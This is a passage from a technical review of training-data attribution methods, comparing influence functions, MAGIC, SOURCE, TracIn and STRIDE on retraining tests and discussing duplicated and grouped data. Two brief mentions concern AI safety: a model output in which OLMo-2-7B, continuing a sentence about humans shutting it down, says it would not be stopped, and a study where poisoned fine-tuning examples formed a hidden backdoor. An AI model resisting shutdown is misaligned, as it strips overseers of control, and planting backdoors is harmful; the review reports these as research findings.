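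Some optimizers make linear scores uninformative even with complete records. Lion, which Fan and colleagues also studied, combines the current gradient with a running average and keeps only the sign of each entry, so every parameter moves up or down by the same amount. If the average has a weight of 0.9, a new gradient reverses the movement only if it points the other way and is more than nine times as large as the average. A slight change in one example's weight almost never flips a sign at any step of the run, so the exact derivative of the final parameters with respect to that weight is zero almost everywhere. Removing the example completely may still flip many signs and produce a different model.

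## Predicting the results of retraining on random subsets

Removing a single training example usually changes a model too little to distinguish the effect from chance. Most tests of influence scores therefore remove many random examples at once and check whether the scores predict which removals most hurt the model's performance on a query.

### The size of the removal

Ilyas and Engstrom remove between 1% and 20% of the training data at a time. They report the LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual query losses.

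Chen and colleagues exclude examples by leaving them in place and multiplying their loss by zero, so all the other examples stay in the same batch and at the same training step. Deleting the examples would shift the remaining ones into different batches, even with a fixed random seed.

The difficulty of the test depends on p, the fraction of the data removed. If the effects of removing individual texts add up, the spread of the results over random subsets is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Removing half the data then gives a spread about 5 times as large as removing 1%, and, for a training set of 4,608 texts, about 34 times as large as removing a single text. A large removal is therefore easier to detect above the noise of training, but it also takes the model further from the point where a linear approximation is accurate.

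Every subset requires another training run, so most researchers use small models or short fine-tuning runs, and some share their results. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reuses published losses from 100 GPT-2 models, each fine-tuned on a random half of a set of Wikipedia articles.

### Four methods on the same retrained models

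In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in a single test. Bergson is an open-source attribution library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, retrained it 400 times on random subsets, and averaged the correlations over 50 queries.

Two of the methods, EK-FAC and TrackStar, use gradients and curvature from the final checkpoint. SOURCE uses several checkpoints to approximate unrolling. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the query loss with respect to each training example's weight.

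| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation | Pairs of subsets in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 | 93% |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 | 64% |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 | 60% |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 | 57% |

The last column converts the Pearson correlation r into how often a method correctly predicts which of two removals hurts performance on the query more. This share is about ½ + arcsin(r)/π if predictions and results roughly follow a joint normal distribution. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so EK-FAC does only slightly better than chance on any one pair.

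Sampling error can't explain these differences, since the 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.04 either side of the LDS. The comparison between EK-FAC and TrackStar is harder to interpret, because Quirke and colleagues compressed the gradients to 1,024 numbers per module of the network for TrackStar but not for EK-FAC. They also don't report what fraction of the data they removed, so we can't tell how hard the test was for a linear method.

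### Scores for plain gradient similarity

The Bergson comparison doesn't include plain gradient similarity or TracIn. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tested TracIn on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on several instruction datasets and used 100 random subsets for each of the three datasets in the table.

| Method | Alpaca | Tulu | FLAN |
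|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.148 |
| LESS | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.164 |
| LoGRA | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| TF-IDF | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| AirRep | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| STRIDE | 0.243 | 0.161 | 0.193 |

LoGRA is an influence function with compressed gradients, TF-IDF compares the words in two texts, and AirRep compares texts using a representation trained for attribution. TracIn did better than TF-IDF on all three datasets, but its highest score was only 0.148. The curvature correction in LoGRA didn't help here, perhaps because of the compression. On a fourth dataset, Dagli and colleagues report scores of 0.249 for TF-IDF and 0.106 for TracIn, but they retrained on only five subsets, which is too few to rank methods reliably.

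Other tests of gradient similarity on language models give similarly low scores. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on random halves of WikiText, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.221, and their own Bayesian method reached 0.11 after extensive tuning. They say gradient similarity also did better than their method. In the small pretraining runs of Lee and colleagues, single-checkpoint dot products had an LDS close to zero.

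These tests used different models and removed different amounts of data, so a score of 0.15 in one isn't directly comparable to 0.257 in another. Together they suggest that gradient similarity contains some information about the effect of random removals in fine-tuning, but far too little to predict the result of any particular removal.

### Backpropagation through the whole run

MAGIC works backwards through training like the method of Hara and colleagues for SGD, but it also follows Adam's running averages. For one query, it proceeds as follows:

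1. Train the model, keeping enough information to recreate every step exactly.
2. Compute the gradient of the query loss with respect to the final state of the run.
3. Load the state and batch from the last step, and calculate how a small change in each example's weight at that step would have changed the query loss.
4. Use the chain rule to turn the gradient with respect to the state after the step into the gradient with respect to the state before it.
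5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier step, then add up the contributions of each example.

A run with one parameter and two steps shows the calculation. The parameter θ starts at 0, and training uses plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1. The first example has loss ½(θ − 2)², so its gradient is −2 and training moves θ to 0.2. The second has loss ½(θ − 4)², so its gradient is −3.8 and θ moves to 0.58. The query loss is ½(θ − 3)², and its gradient at 0.58 is −2.42.

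We work backwards from the second step. The second example moved θ by 0.38, so the derivative of the query loss with respect to that example's weight is 0.38 × (−2.42) = −0.920. The second step multiplies any earlier displacement by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the query gradient before that step is 0.9 × (−2.42) = −2.178. The first example moved θ by 0.2, so its derivative is 0.2 × (−2.178) = −0.436. Removing an example should change the query loss by minus its derivative.

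| Examples removed | Predicted rise in query loss | Actual rise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.436 | 0.452 | 4% |
| Second | 0.920 | 0.992 | 7% |
| Both | 1.355 | 1.572 | 14% |

The derivatives are exact, but the linear predictions still have errors, and the error is largest when both examples are missing.

In a real run, saving the full state at every step would take too much storage. Ilyas and Engstrom save only a few states and recompute the others as needed. For T steps, the number of saved states grows with log T, but the computation grows with T log T. Quirke and colleagues propose storing about √T states instead, which keeps the computation proportional to T. In a run of 400 steps, for example, a program could save every twentieth state and rerun 20 steps at a time as it works backward through the run.

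### MAGIC's results and their decline

Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter language model, on about 300,000 instruction examples. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. The queries were 32 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing.

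MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure. EK-FAC's and TRAK's predictions were off by orders of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed increased, up to 20%. Chen and colleagues found that the size of this decline depends heavily on the training setup. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.91 after removing 1% of the data and 0.78 after removing 5%. For a small GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases. The classifier's results show that a linear prediction can lose considerable accuracy even when 95% of the data remains.

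### Whether linearity is to blame

MAGIC, EK-FAC and TrackStar all give each example a fixed score and predict the effect of removing a set of examples by adding their scores. MAGIC predicts these removals almost perfectly, so adding scores can't be the main reason the other methods fail in the GPT-2 test. They fail because they calculate the scores from one checkpoint, or a few, instead of the whole training run.

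But the shortcut can combine errors from taking gradients too late, ignoring timing, compressing the gradients and using a formula that doesn't match Adam. The comparison doesn't separate these errors, so it can't show how much a better curvature estimate alone would help.

Part of the gap may also arise because the methods predict different things. MAGIC predicts what would have happened in this particular run, with the same initialization and data order. The formulas behind EK-FAC and SOURCE leave out the order in which training used the examples, so they cannot account for some of what the test measures.

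Suppose each example's effect in a training run is the sum of a part common to all runs and an independent part specific to that run. If the common part accounts for a share c of the variance, the effects in two runs have a correlation of c, and even a perfect estimate of the common part has a correlation of only √c with the effects in one run.

In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the rank correlation between the scores from two runs never exceeded 0.09. If c were 0.09 in the GPT-2 test, a perfect method for predicting average effects would have an LDS of about 0.3, not much above EK-FAC's 0.257. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model may agree much more closely, but Quirke and colleagues do not report the agreement, so one can't tell how much of EK-FAC's low score is due to a poor estimate of the average and how much to the peculiarities of a single run.

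Either way, EK-FAC's low score counts against using it to explain an existing model, but counts less against using it to choose data for a future run.

### Conditions behind the high scores

Ilyas and Engstrom, Chen and colleagues, and Quirke and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models only during fine-tuning. The image classifiers in these tests were trained from scratch, and the exact derivative also did fairly well in the short pretraining runs of Lee and colleagues. These results do not establish that a linear prediction would remain accurate over hundreds of thousands of pretraining steps.

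Many standard training procedures also lack the smoothness that MAGIC requires. One cause is the square root in Adam's denominator. The slope of √v becomes infinite as v approaches zero, so a tiny change in a parameter's squared gradients can greatly change its step size. Ilyas and Engstrom limit the slope by adding a small constant inside the root. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the slope never exceeds 500.

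The added constant also changes the training, because parameters whose gradients are usually well below 0.001 take smaller steps than under ordinary Adam. If a developer trained a model without the constant, MAGIC can explain a similar model trained with it, but the two models may depend on their data differently.

Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. MAGIC then can't score the examples used in those early steps, although some of them may have had large effects.

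The amount of computation MAGIC needs is another obstacle. Each query requires a separate backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one query on the CIFAR-10 classifier, MAGIC took only 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But each additional query adds to MAGIC's computation and hardly changes that of the other two.

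At that rate, scoring 50 queries takes as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs. An auditor who already knows which texts to remove can retrain once without them, which takes less compute than using MAGIC and gives results for every query at once. MAGIC is more useful when there is one important query and many possible removals.

Finally, the removals were random, so the high scores are weak evidence about deleting every text on one subject.

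### The limit set by random variation

Many LDS tests retrain with new random seeds. This adds noise to the results, so even a perfect prediction of the average result across seeds can get a low score.

Suppose the average query loss varies between subsets with standard deviation τ, while different seeds make the loss on the same subset vary with standard deviation σ. If researchers average R retrained models for each subset, the highest correlation that a prediction of the average can be expected to reach is

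τ / √(τ² + σ²/R)

| Seed noise σ compared with subset effect τ | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 20 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 times as large | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 10 times as large | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Removing less data has a smaller effect, so tests that remove less fall lower in the table. An LDS of 0.3 could therefore come from a poor method in a test with little noise or from a nearly perfect method in a noisy test. MAGIC's tests avoid this limit because they fix the seed.

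Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, reduced this noise by retraining several times on each of 100 subsets. They used 5 seeds per subset for fine-tuning GPT-2 and up to 100 seeds for small regression models. Averaging more runs raised the scores of most of the stronger methods. When they removed only one example at a time, every method's score dropped sharply, as the formula predicts when the removal's effect is small compared with the noise.

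The influence scores are also noisy, because they come from particular trained models. Bae and colleagues averaged the scores from ten models and compared these averages with the scores from a single model. The table shows their results for a small network that classifies images of clothing, with a random half of the data removed.

| Method | LDS with one model | LDS with ten models |
|---|---|---|
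| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Averaging helped the influence function a lot but made almost no difference to TracIn. This suggests that most of TracIn's error came from its formula rather than from quirks of the single model used to calculate the scores.

HYDRA evaluates an example's gradient at each step that used it and compares it with the query gradient at the end of training, but it treats the curvature at all the steps in between as zero. It does worse than TracIn, even though it has access to the whole run and TracIn needs only a few checkpoints. At least in this test, saving more of the run didn't help without also calculating how later training changed the effect of each update.

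### SOURCE and the length of training

SOURCE is Bae and colleagues' attempt to account for later training without revisiting every step. It divides the training run into a few segments, usually three, and assumes that the average gradients, curvature and learning rate stay constant within each segment. The long product of matrices in the unrolling formula then reduces to a simple function of the curvature.

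Take a segment of K steps with learning rate η, and a direction in which the loss has curvature h. Two quantities describe what happens to an example:

share of an earlier effect that survives the segment ≈ exp(−ηKh)

total effect of the updates within the segment ∝ (1 − exp(−ηKh)) / h

The second formula replaces the factor 1/h in the influence function. The next table compares the two for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The last column contains the sum of the updates, as in gradient similarity.

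| Curvature h | Influence function | SOURCE, one segment | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 10 |

In the steep direction, SOURCE agrees with the influence function because later steps quickly undo most of each update. In the shallow direction, it is close to gradient similarity because nearly all of each update remains. The influence function greatly overestimates the effect there because it assumes that training reaches the minimum, which would take far more than 100 steps.

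An influence function with damping constant λ = 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here, gives 0.48 and 9.1 in the two directions, close to SOURCE's values. The right amount of damping therefore depends on how long the model trained and how large its steps were.

When training is divided into several segments, SOURCE multiplies an example's effect in one segment by the fraction of that effect that survives each later segment. It can therefore distinguish data from separate stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. Within a segment, it estimates the average effect over possible orders of the data, so it gives no information about order there. This limits its score in a fixed-order test like the one in *Bergson*.

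SOURCE needs curvature estimates and gradients at every checkpoint it uses, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much computation as an influence function. A faster version first averages the parameters in each segment. On the clothing images, this lowered the LDS from 0.46 to 0.42. Bae and colleagues warn that assuming constant gradients and curvature within each segment may be unreasonable for pretraining large language models. Using more segments would make the assumption more realistic but require more computation.

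### Sharing backward passes between queries

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation MAGIC needs for large numbers of queries. Their method, sketched metadifferentiation, relies on the fact that a backward pass started from any weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the queries' influence scores. One can then try to approximate the scores for 500 queries from 50 well-chosen sums.

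After each backward pass, the method runs one forward pass through training to find how much each query's scores overlap with the scores it has just measured. It then approximates each query's scores with the closest combination of the measured ones. If many queries depend on the same training examples in similar ways, a few measurements should be enough to approximate the scores for most of them.

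Chen and colleagues developed two rules for choosing the sums. MAGE aims to reproduce the whole table of scores with the smallest total error, which favours queries with large scores. SPELL gives all queries equal importance, as the LDS does. For 500 queries on the children's-story model, with 1% of the data removed, they obtained these results:

| Method | LDS with 50 backward passes | LDS with 100 backward passes |
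|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.393 | 0.545 |
| Random sums of queries | 0.319 | 0.454 |
| MAGE | 0.298 | 0.434 |
| MAGIC on the first 50 or 100 queries only | 0.268 | 0.412 |

MAGIC with all 500 passes reached 0.995, so using a tenth as many backward passes lost more than half of the accuracy. If the 500 queries had completely unrelated scores of equal size, 50 random sums would give an LDS of about √(50/500), or 0.316, and 100 would give 0.447. The actual results for random sums were almost the same. This suggests that different queries depend on the training data in largely different ways, so they have little in common that would let fewer backward passes predict them all accurately.

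For the image classifier, MAGE's small total error was misleading. With 100 backward passes, MAGE reproduced the table of scores with a relative error of only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34. A few queries had such large scores that MAGE could have a small total error while doing badly on the typical query.

### Attribution without parameter gradients

STRIDE avoids parameter gradients. Dagli and colleagues divide the training data into many overlapping subsets. They leave the trained model unchanged and, for each subset, train a small correction to the model's outputs based on its internal activations. The correction is trained to improve predictions on the texts in the subset while changing other predictions as little as possible. Another term in the training objective encourages the effects of different subsets to be additive.

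To attribute a query, STRIDE applies each correction and records how much it changes the query loss. It then fits a score for each text to these changes, with a penalty that sets most scores to zero. There are far more texts than subsets, so without the penalty many sets of scores would fit equally well. In the largest pretraining experiment, STRIDE typically gave nonzero scores to only 56 of about 11 million texts per query.

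Dagli and colleagues describe the corrections as mimicking the effects of retraining, but train them without any retrained models. The corrections learn what helps the finished model predict a group of texts, which may differ from what the model would have lost if it had been trained without those texts.

STRIDE was tested on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, all pretrained from scratch. Each of the 256 random subsets contained about 30% of the data. STRIDE's LDS ranged from 0.158 to 0.179 across the four models. LoGRA's ranged from 0.113 to 0.127 on the same models, and AirRep's from 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller ones. For the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours to score 500 queries, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA and 116 for AirRep.

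These are some of the few LDS results for complete pretraining runs, and even the best corresponds to predicting only about 3% of the variation between subsets. Removing 70% of the data is a severe test of any method that adds up individual effects, and noise between training runs may lower the LDS further. The experiment can't separate these causes from errors in the influence scores.

Scores this low don't justify treating the top-ranked text as the cause of an output. In one example, Dagli and colleagues asked the open model OLMo-2-7B to continue a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, and it wrote that it would not be stopped. The text with the highest STRIDE score was advice to federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown. The two share a word, but finding out whether the advice affected the output would require retraining the model without it.

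## Duplicates and groups whose effects do not add up

Removing a random 1% of a corpus rarely removes every text with the same content. If an article appears on twenty websites, all twenty copies remain about 82% of the time. But the article's publisher wants to know what the model would do without any of them. Attribution methods usually estimate this by adding up the copies' scores, and the total is correct only if each copy has the same effect whether or not the others are in the corpus.

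### Twenty copies of one fact

Suppose that after a model trains on n copies of a text that states a fact, its recall (the probability that it correctly answers a question about the fact) is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. One copy gives a recall of 0.5, two give 0.75, and every further copy halves the remaining gap to 1. Real learning curves are less regular, but they also flatten out once the model knows the fact. With 20 copies, recall is 0.999999, and removing one copy lowers it by 0.5²⁰, about one in a million.

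| Copies removed | Sum of the single effects | Actual fall in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.00001 | 0.03 |
| 19 | 0.00002 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 1.0 |

Adding up the individual effects of all 20 copies underestimates their combined effect by a factor of about 50,000, even though each individual effect is exactly right. Better scores can't solve this problem. If the order of training doesn't matter, identical copies should all get the same score. A score of 0.05, which is each copy's Shapley value, correctly predicts the effect of removing all 20. But it also predicts that removing 10 would cut recall in half, when recall would fall by only a thousandth.

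The exact derivative that MAGIC computes has the same weakness, because it is only the slope at the flat end of the curve. Adding a second-order term to the linear prediction raises the predicted effect of removing all 20 copies to about 0.0001, which is still far from 1. Random-subset tests are unlikely to expose the error. Even if researchers remove half the data at a time, only about one subset in a million will lack all the copies, and average recall will still be 0.997.

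The sum of individual effects can also be too large. Suppose one text says which town a singer comes from, another says which river runs through that town, and the model needs both to name the river in the singer's home town. Removing either text loses the answer, so each has an effect of 1 and the sum is 2, but removing both still loses only one answer. Interactions can also make apparently ineffective data matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned fine-tuning examples did little alone but created a hidden backdoor when clean, contrasting examples were added.

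### Gradient scores for a fact the model already knows

Gradients shrink as a model learns, and this affects raw and normalized scores differently. Logistic regression gives the simplest case. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write the gradient of its loss as (σ − y)x, where x is the vector of input features, y is the correct label (0 or 1) and σ is the probability the model gives to label 1. For a training example z and a query q that both have label 1, the dot product of the gradients is

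(1 − σ_z)(1 − σ_q) (x_z · x_q)

The first two factors are the model's remaining errors on the two examples. Dividing by the gradients' lengths cancels both errors, so the cosine depends only on the features. If z is an exact copy of q and the features have unit length, the scores are as follows.

| Probability of the correct answer | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1 |
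| 0.999999 | 0.000000000001 | 1 |

In the last row, a nearly irrelevant example can outrank the copy. If its features have a cosine of 0.1 with the query's and the model gives its label a probability of 0.5, its dot product with the query is 0.5 × 0.000001 × 0.1, or 50,000 times the copy's. The cosine ranks the copy first, with 1 against 0.1, so it is better for finding duplicates. But the copy gets a cosine of 1 whether it is the only source of the fact or one of twenty, and removing it has very different effects in the two cases.

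In language models, the gradient of the next-token loss has the same kind of error factor for each token, so it also shrinks as the probability of the correct token approaches 1. The gradient of a whole passage therefore comes mostly from tokens the model still predicts badly. For two differently worded statements of a well-known fact, the cosine may mostly reflect the parts unrelated to the fact. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment on language models. Using a checkpoint from before the model learned the fact would avoid the tiny gradients, but it wouldn't make the effects of the copies add up.

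### Counterfactual memorization

Researchers who study memorization encountered the problem of duplicates through a different measure. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang defined how much an image classifier memorizes a label by comparing models trained with and without the example. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to language models and called it counterfactual memorization. They train many models on random subsets of a dataset and calculate

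influence of z on q = average loss on q without z − average loss on q with z

If z and q are the same text, the result is that text's counterfactual memorization, also called self-influence. This is a measured counterfactual effect, so it has none of the errors of a gradient approximation, but it can still be misleading about what the model has memorized.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* by measuring the influence of every training text on every other. Their dataset had 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand were unique, and the other 500 were five versions each of 100 records: the original and four near-duplicates, each with one token of the answer replaced by a random one. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of the records. They measured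 each record's influence by comparing the roughly 500 models trained on it with the roughly 500 trained without it.

BLEU, which scores overlapping wording from 0 to 1, measured how much of a record the model could reproduce by comparing its answer to the record's question with the original answer.

| Average over records | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
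| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique ones, yet the model's answers for them were five times as close to the original text. Ranking records by self-influence to find privacy or copyright risks would therefore put them in the wrong order. The model reproduced the text only approximately. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" comes from, a model trained on all five versions correctly answered that a fish wholesaler invented it to appeal to the American market, but it got his name and the date wrong.

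The last row of the table suggests a way to find duplicates. A unique record has far more influence on itself than any other record has on it, while a near-duplicate has almost as much influence on a record as the record itself. Meeus and colleagues therefore searched CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for images with a low ratio of self-influence to the largest influence from any other image. They measured influence with 1,000 image classifiers trained on random subsets. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a nearly identical photograph had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The full list of influences thus reveals duplicates that self-influence alone does not, but training 1,000 large language models to obtain it is infeasible.

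Averaging over random halves of the dataset also makes duplicates look less redundant than they are in a model trained on all of it. If recall after training on n copies is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, a single copy has a self-influence of 0.5. With five copies, each has an average self-influence of 0.16, because a random half usually contains only some of the others. The ratio of 3.2 happens to be close to the 2.8 that Meeus and colleagues measured. But removing one of five copies from the full dataset lowers recall by only 0.03, a sixteenth of the effect of a single copy. The self-influence of a duplicated text in a deployed model may therefore be much lower than these experiments suggest.

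About 31 of the 1,000 language models must have trained, by chance, on none of the five versions of a given record. Comparing these models with those that trained on all five versions would have measured their joint effect directly, but Meeus and colleagues report only the influence of one version at a time.

### Adding up influence functions in simple models

Earlier work on groups was encouraging. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and images. For each dataset, they chose 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. To make the task hard, they made most groups coherent, for instance by clustering similar examples or collecting those with the most influence on a test example. They then retrained without each group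 and compared the actual effects with the summed influence estimates. The rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the sums were usually too small, often by a large factor.

The high correlations may partly reflect the hundredfold range of group sizes, because larger groups tend to have both larger sums and larger effects. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial datasets in which the correlation disappeared or the prediction had the wrong sign. They left open whether the results would hold for neural networks.

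The sums are too small because the influence function uses the curvature of the loss on the full dataset. Removing a group also removes its contribution to that curvature, which lets the parameters move further. In linear regression one can calculate the difference exactly for identical copies. The leverage h of a training example measures how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on its own label. If v is the influence function's estimate for one copy, a result of Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, implies that removing all c copies has the effect

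cv / (1 − ch)

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, try to correct the error while keeping the scores additive. They compute each example's score with the curvature recomputed without that example, then add up the corrected scores. In linear and logistic regression, the correction just divides the ordinary score by 1 − h. The table compares the sums of the ordinary and corrected scores with the exact effect of removing 20 copies, in multiples of v.

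| Leverage of each copy | Sum of influence functions | Sum of rescaled scores | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 20.2 | 25 |
| 0.04 | 20 | 20.8 | 100 |
| 0.049 | 20 | 21.0 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the copies almost completely determine the prediction for their own input, since 20 × 0.049 is close to 1. Koh and colleagues found the same pattern in their analysis of logistic regression, where the sum falls furthest short of the actual effect when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same direction. If this holds for language models, adding up scores would be least reliable for copied material that has no independent source, such as a publisher's exclusive reporting that appears on many sites.

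Rescaling barely helps with copies because each correction is calculated as if the other 19 were still in the training data. It works well for less redundant groups. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data from logistic regression models for images, emails and sound recordings, and the rescaled sums nearly always came close to the effect of retraining. On a dataset of cat and dog photographs, the ordinary sums ranked groups wrongly because the size of the error depended on how the researchers had chosen the group. Their guarantee for the rescaled sums assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated directions, which is false for duplicates.

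### Finding the most influential group

An auditor may not know in advance which texts belong together and may want the group whose removal would change an output the most. The usual method scores every text and takes those with the highest scores. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail even in linear regression with the exact leave-one-out effects as scores, for two reasons:

- In amplification, a group has a larger effect than the sum of its members' effects. Several similar examples with modest individual effects can then matter more together than the top-ranked examples.
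- In cancellation, removing two examples has less effect than removing one of them, even though each has a positive effect alone.

One improvement is to remove the highest-scoring example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this identified groups with greater influence than a single ranking did, in experiments on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network. It can deal with cancellation because each new set of scores is computed without the examples already removed.

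It can still fail with duplicates. In the recall example, the search would reach the twenty copies only after taking out every text whose removal lowers recall by more than one in a million, and the copies' scores would stay tiny until most of them were gone. Refitting a large language model after every removal would also take too much computation to be practical.

Hu and colleagues criticize the LDS for assuming that effects add up, so a high score may partly reflect how well a method fits that assumption. MAGIC's high scores show that the assumption can be a good one, at least when training examples are removed at random.

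### Adding interactions between pairs

Heo and colleagues tested such groups in neural networks and tried to correct the sum. If δ is the shift in parameters that the influence function predicts for removing the whole group, they estimate the change in query loss as

∇ℓ(θ, q) · δ + ½ δ · H_q δ

where H_q is the curvature of the query loss. The first term is the usual sum. The second contains a contribution from every pair of examples in the group, which is positive if the two have similar effects on the query and negative if their effects are opposed.

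They removed groups of similar examples from six combinations of dataset and model, ranging from logistic regression to a nine-layer image network, and retrained from scratch. The rank correlation for ordinary summed influence was high for handwritten digits but close to zero in the harder cases. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation by up to 0.67. TracIn and TRAK did about as well as ordinary influence functions. The high correlations that Koh and colleagues found therefore don't extend to neural networks in general, and plain gradient similarity has the same difficulty with related groups as the curvature-corrected score.

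In logistic regression, each pair's contribution to the correction is multiplied by the model's remaining errors on both examples. These errors are small for copies of a fact the model has learned well, so the contribution can be as negligible as the raw dot product, unless the inverse curvature is large enough to compensate.

Heo and colleagues also tested the interaction term for choosing a language model's fine-tuning data. Each method picked about 13,500 examples from a pool of 270,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each selection. The table gives the average over seven tasks and the results on two sets of mathematics problems.

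| Selection method | Average of seven tasks | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 | 24.7 |
| Highest influence functions | 57.3 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 41.8 | 8.8 |
| Influence with interactions | 66.9 | 52.7 | 30.9 |

On average, the examples with the highest individual scores were worse training data than a random selection. Heo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the top-ranked examples tend to resemble one another. In their experiments on handwritten digits, small selections based on individual scores came from only a few of the ten digits, which supports this explanation. The Llama results show that interactions matter in a language model of realistic size, but they concern adding data, not removing it.

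### Members with opposite effects

A group's total influence score can hide opposing effects as well as redundancy. Suppose two publishers each have 100 articles in a corpus. Every article from the first has a score of 0, while the second has 50 articles with a score of 1 and 50 with a score of −1. Both totals are 0, but removing only the second publisher's positive-scoring articles, or only its negative-scoring ones, could have a large effect.

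Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of cancellation in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They prove that the summed influence function treats a group as if all its members had the average effect. They measure what the average leaves out by half the variance of the members' scores, which is 0 for the first publisher and 0.5 for the second.

They tested whether a larger spread goes with a larger error in three image classifiers: a logistic regression, a small network for handwritten digits and a deeper one for photographs. When they removed random groups containing 1% of the data, the median rank correlation between the spread and the squared error of the sum was 0.87, 0.70 and 0.53 respectively. It fell to between 0.12 and 0.15 for groups containing half the data, so the spread is a useful warning only when the removed group is small.

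Choi and colleagues then divided each group into two clusters with similar gradients and gave each cluster's contribution its own weight to account for the curvature lost when the examples are removed. They compared this with using one weight for the whole group, and scored both by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike a rank correlation, falls when predictions are the wrong size. The sum already ranked the groups well, and the second weight improved the median R² only slightly, from 0.891 to 0.945 for the logistic regression, from 0.993 to 0.995 for the digit network and from 0.965 to 0.975 for the photograph network.

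The argument about averages applies to any method that adds up scores, including gradient similarity in language models. An auditor who reports a total for a publisher or a subject should therefore also report how much the individual scores vary. The accuracy figures do not carry over, because Choi and colleagues tested only image models and random groups. They also measured error against the PBRF, which stays close to the trained model, instead of against retraining.

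A small spread in the scores does not guarantee that their total is right, either. Twenty identical copies have the same score, so the spread is zero, yet in the recall example their sum is wrong by a factor of 50,000. Finding out what the model would know without any of the copies requires removing them all and retraining from scratch, as experiments with filtered corpora do.

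## Tests that remove grammar or facts from the corpus

Retraining a model takes a lot of compute, so most studies of pretraining data instead collect the passages with the highest influence scores and check whether they are relevant to the output. A passage is relevant if a reader would accept it as a source, for example because it states the fact in question, and influential if the output would have been different without it.

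A passage that states a fact may have no effect on the model because many other passages state the same fact. A passage that never mentions a particular person may still help the model predict that person's nationality, because it links similar names to a country. Relevance alone therefore can't establish which passages the model learned from.

### Passages that state a fact

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on facts it did not know, and tested whether attribution methods could find the training examples that stated those facts. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 keyword search did better than TracIn. A year later, Grosse and colleagues read the top-scoring pretraining passages for models of several sizes. For the larger models, these passages shared less wording with the query and related to it more abstractly. Both studies judged passages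 by their content, not by retraining the models without them.

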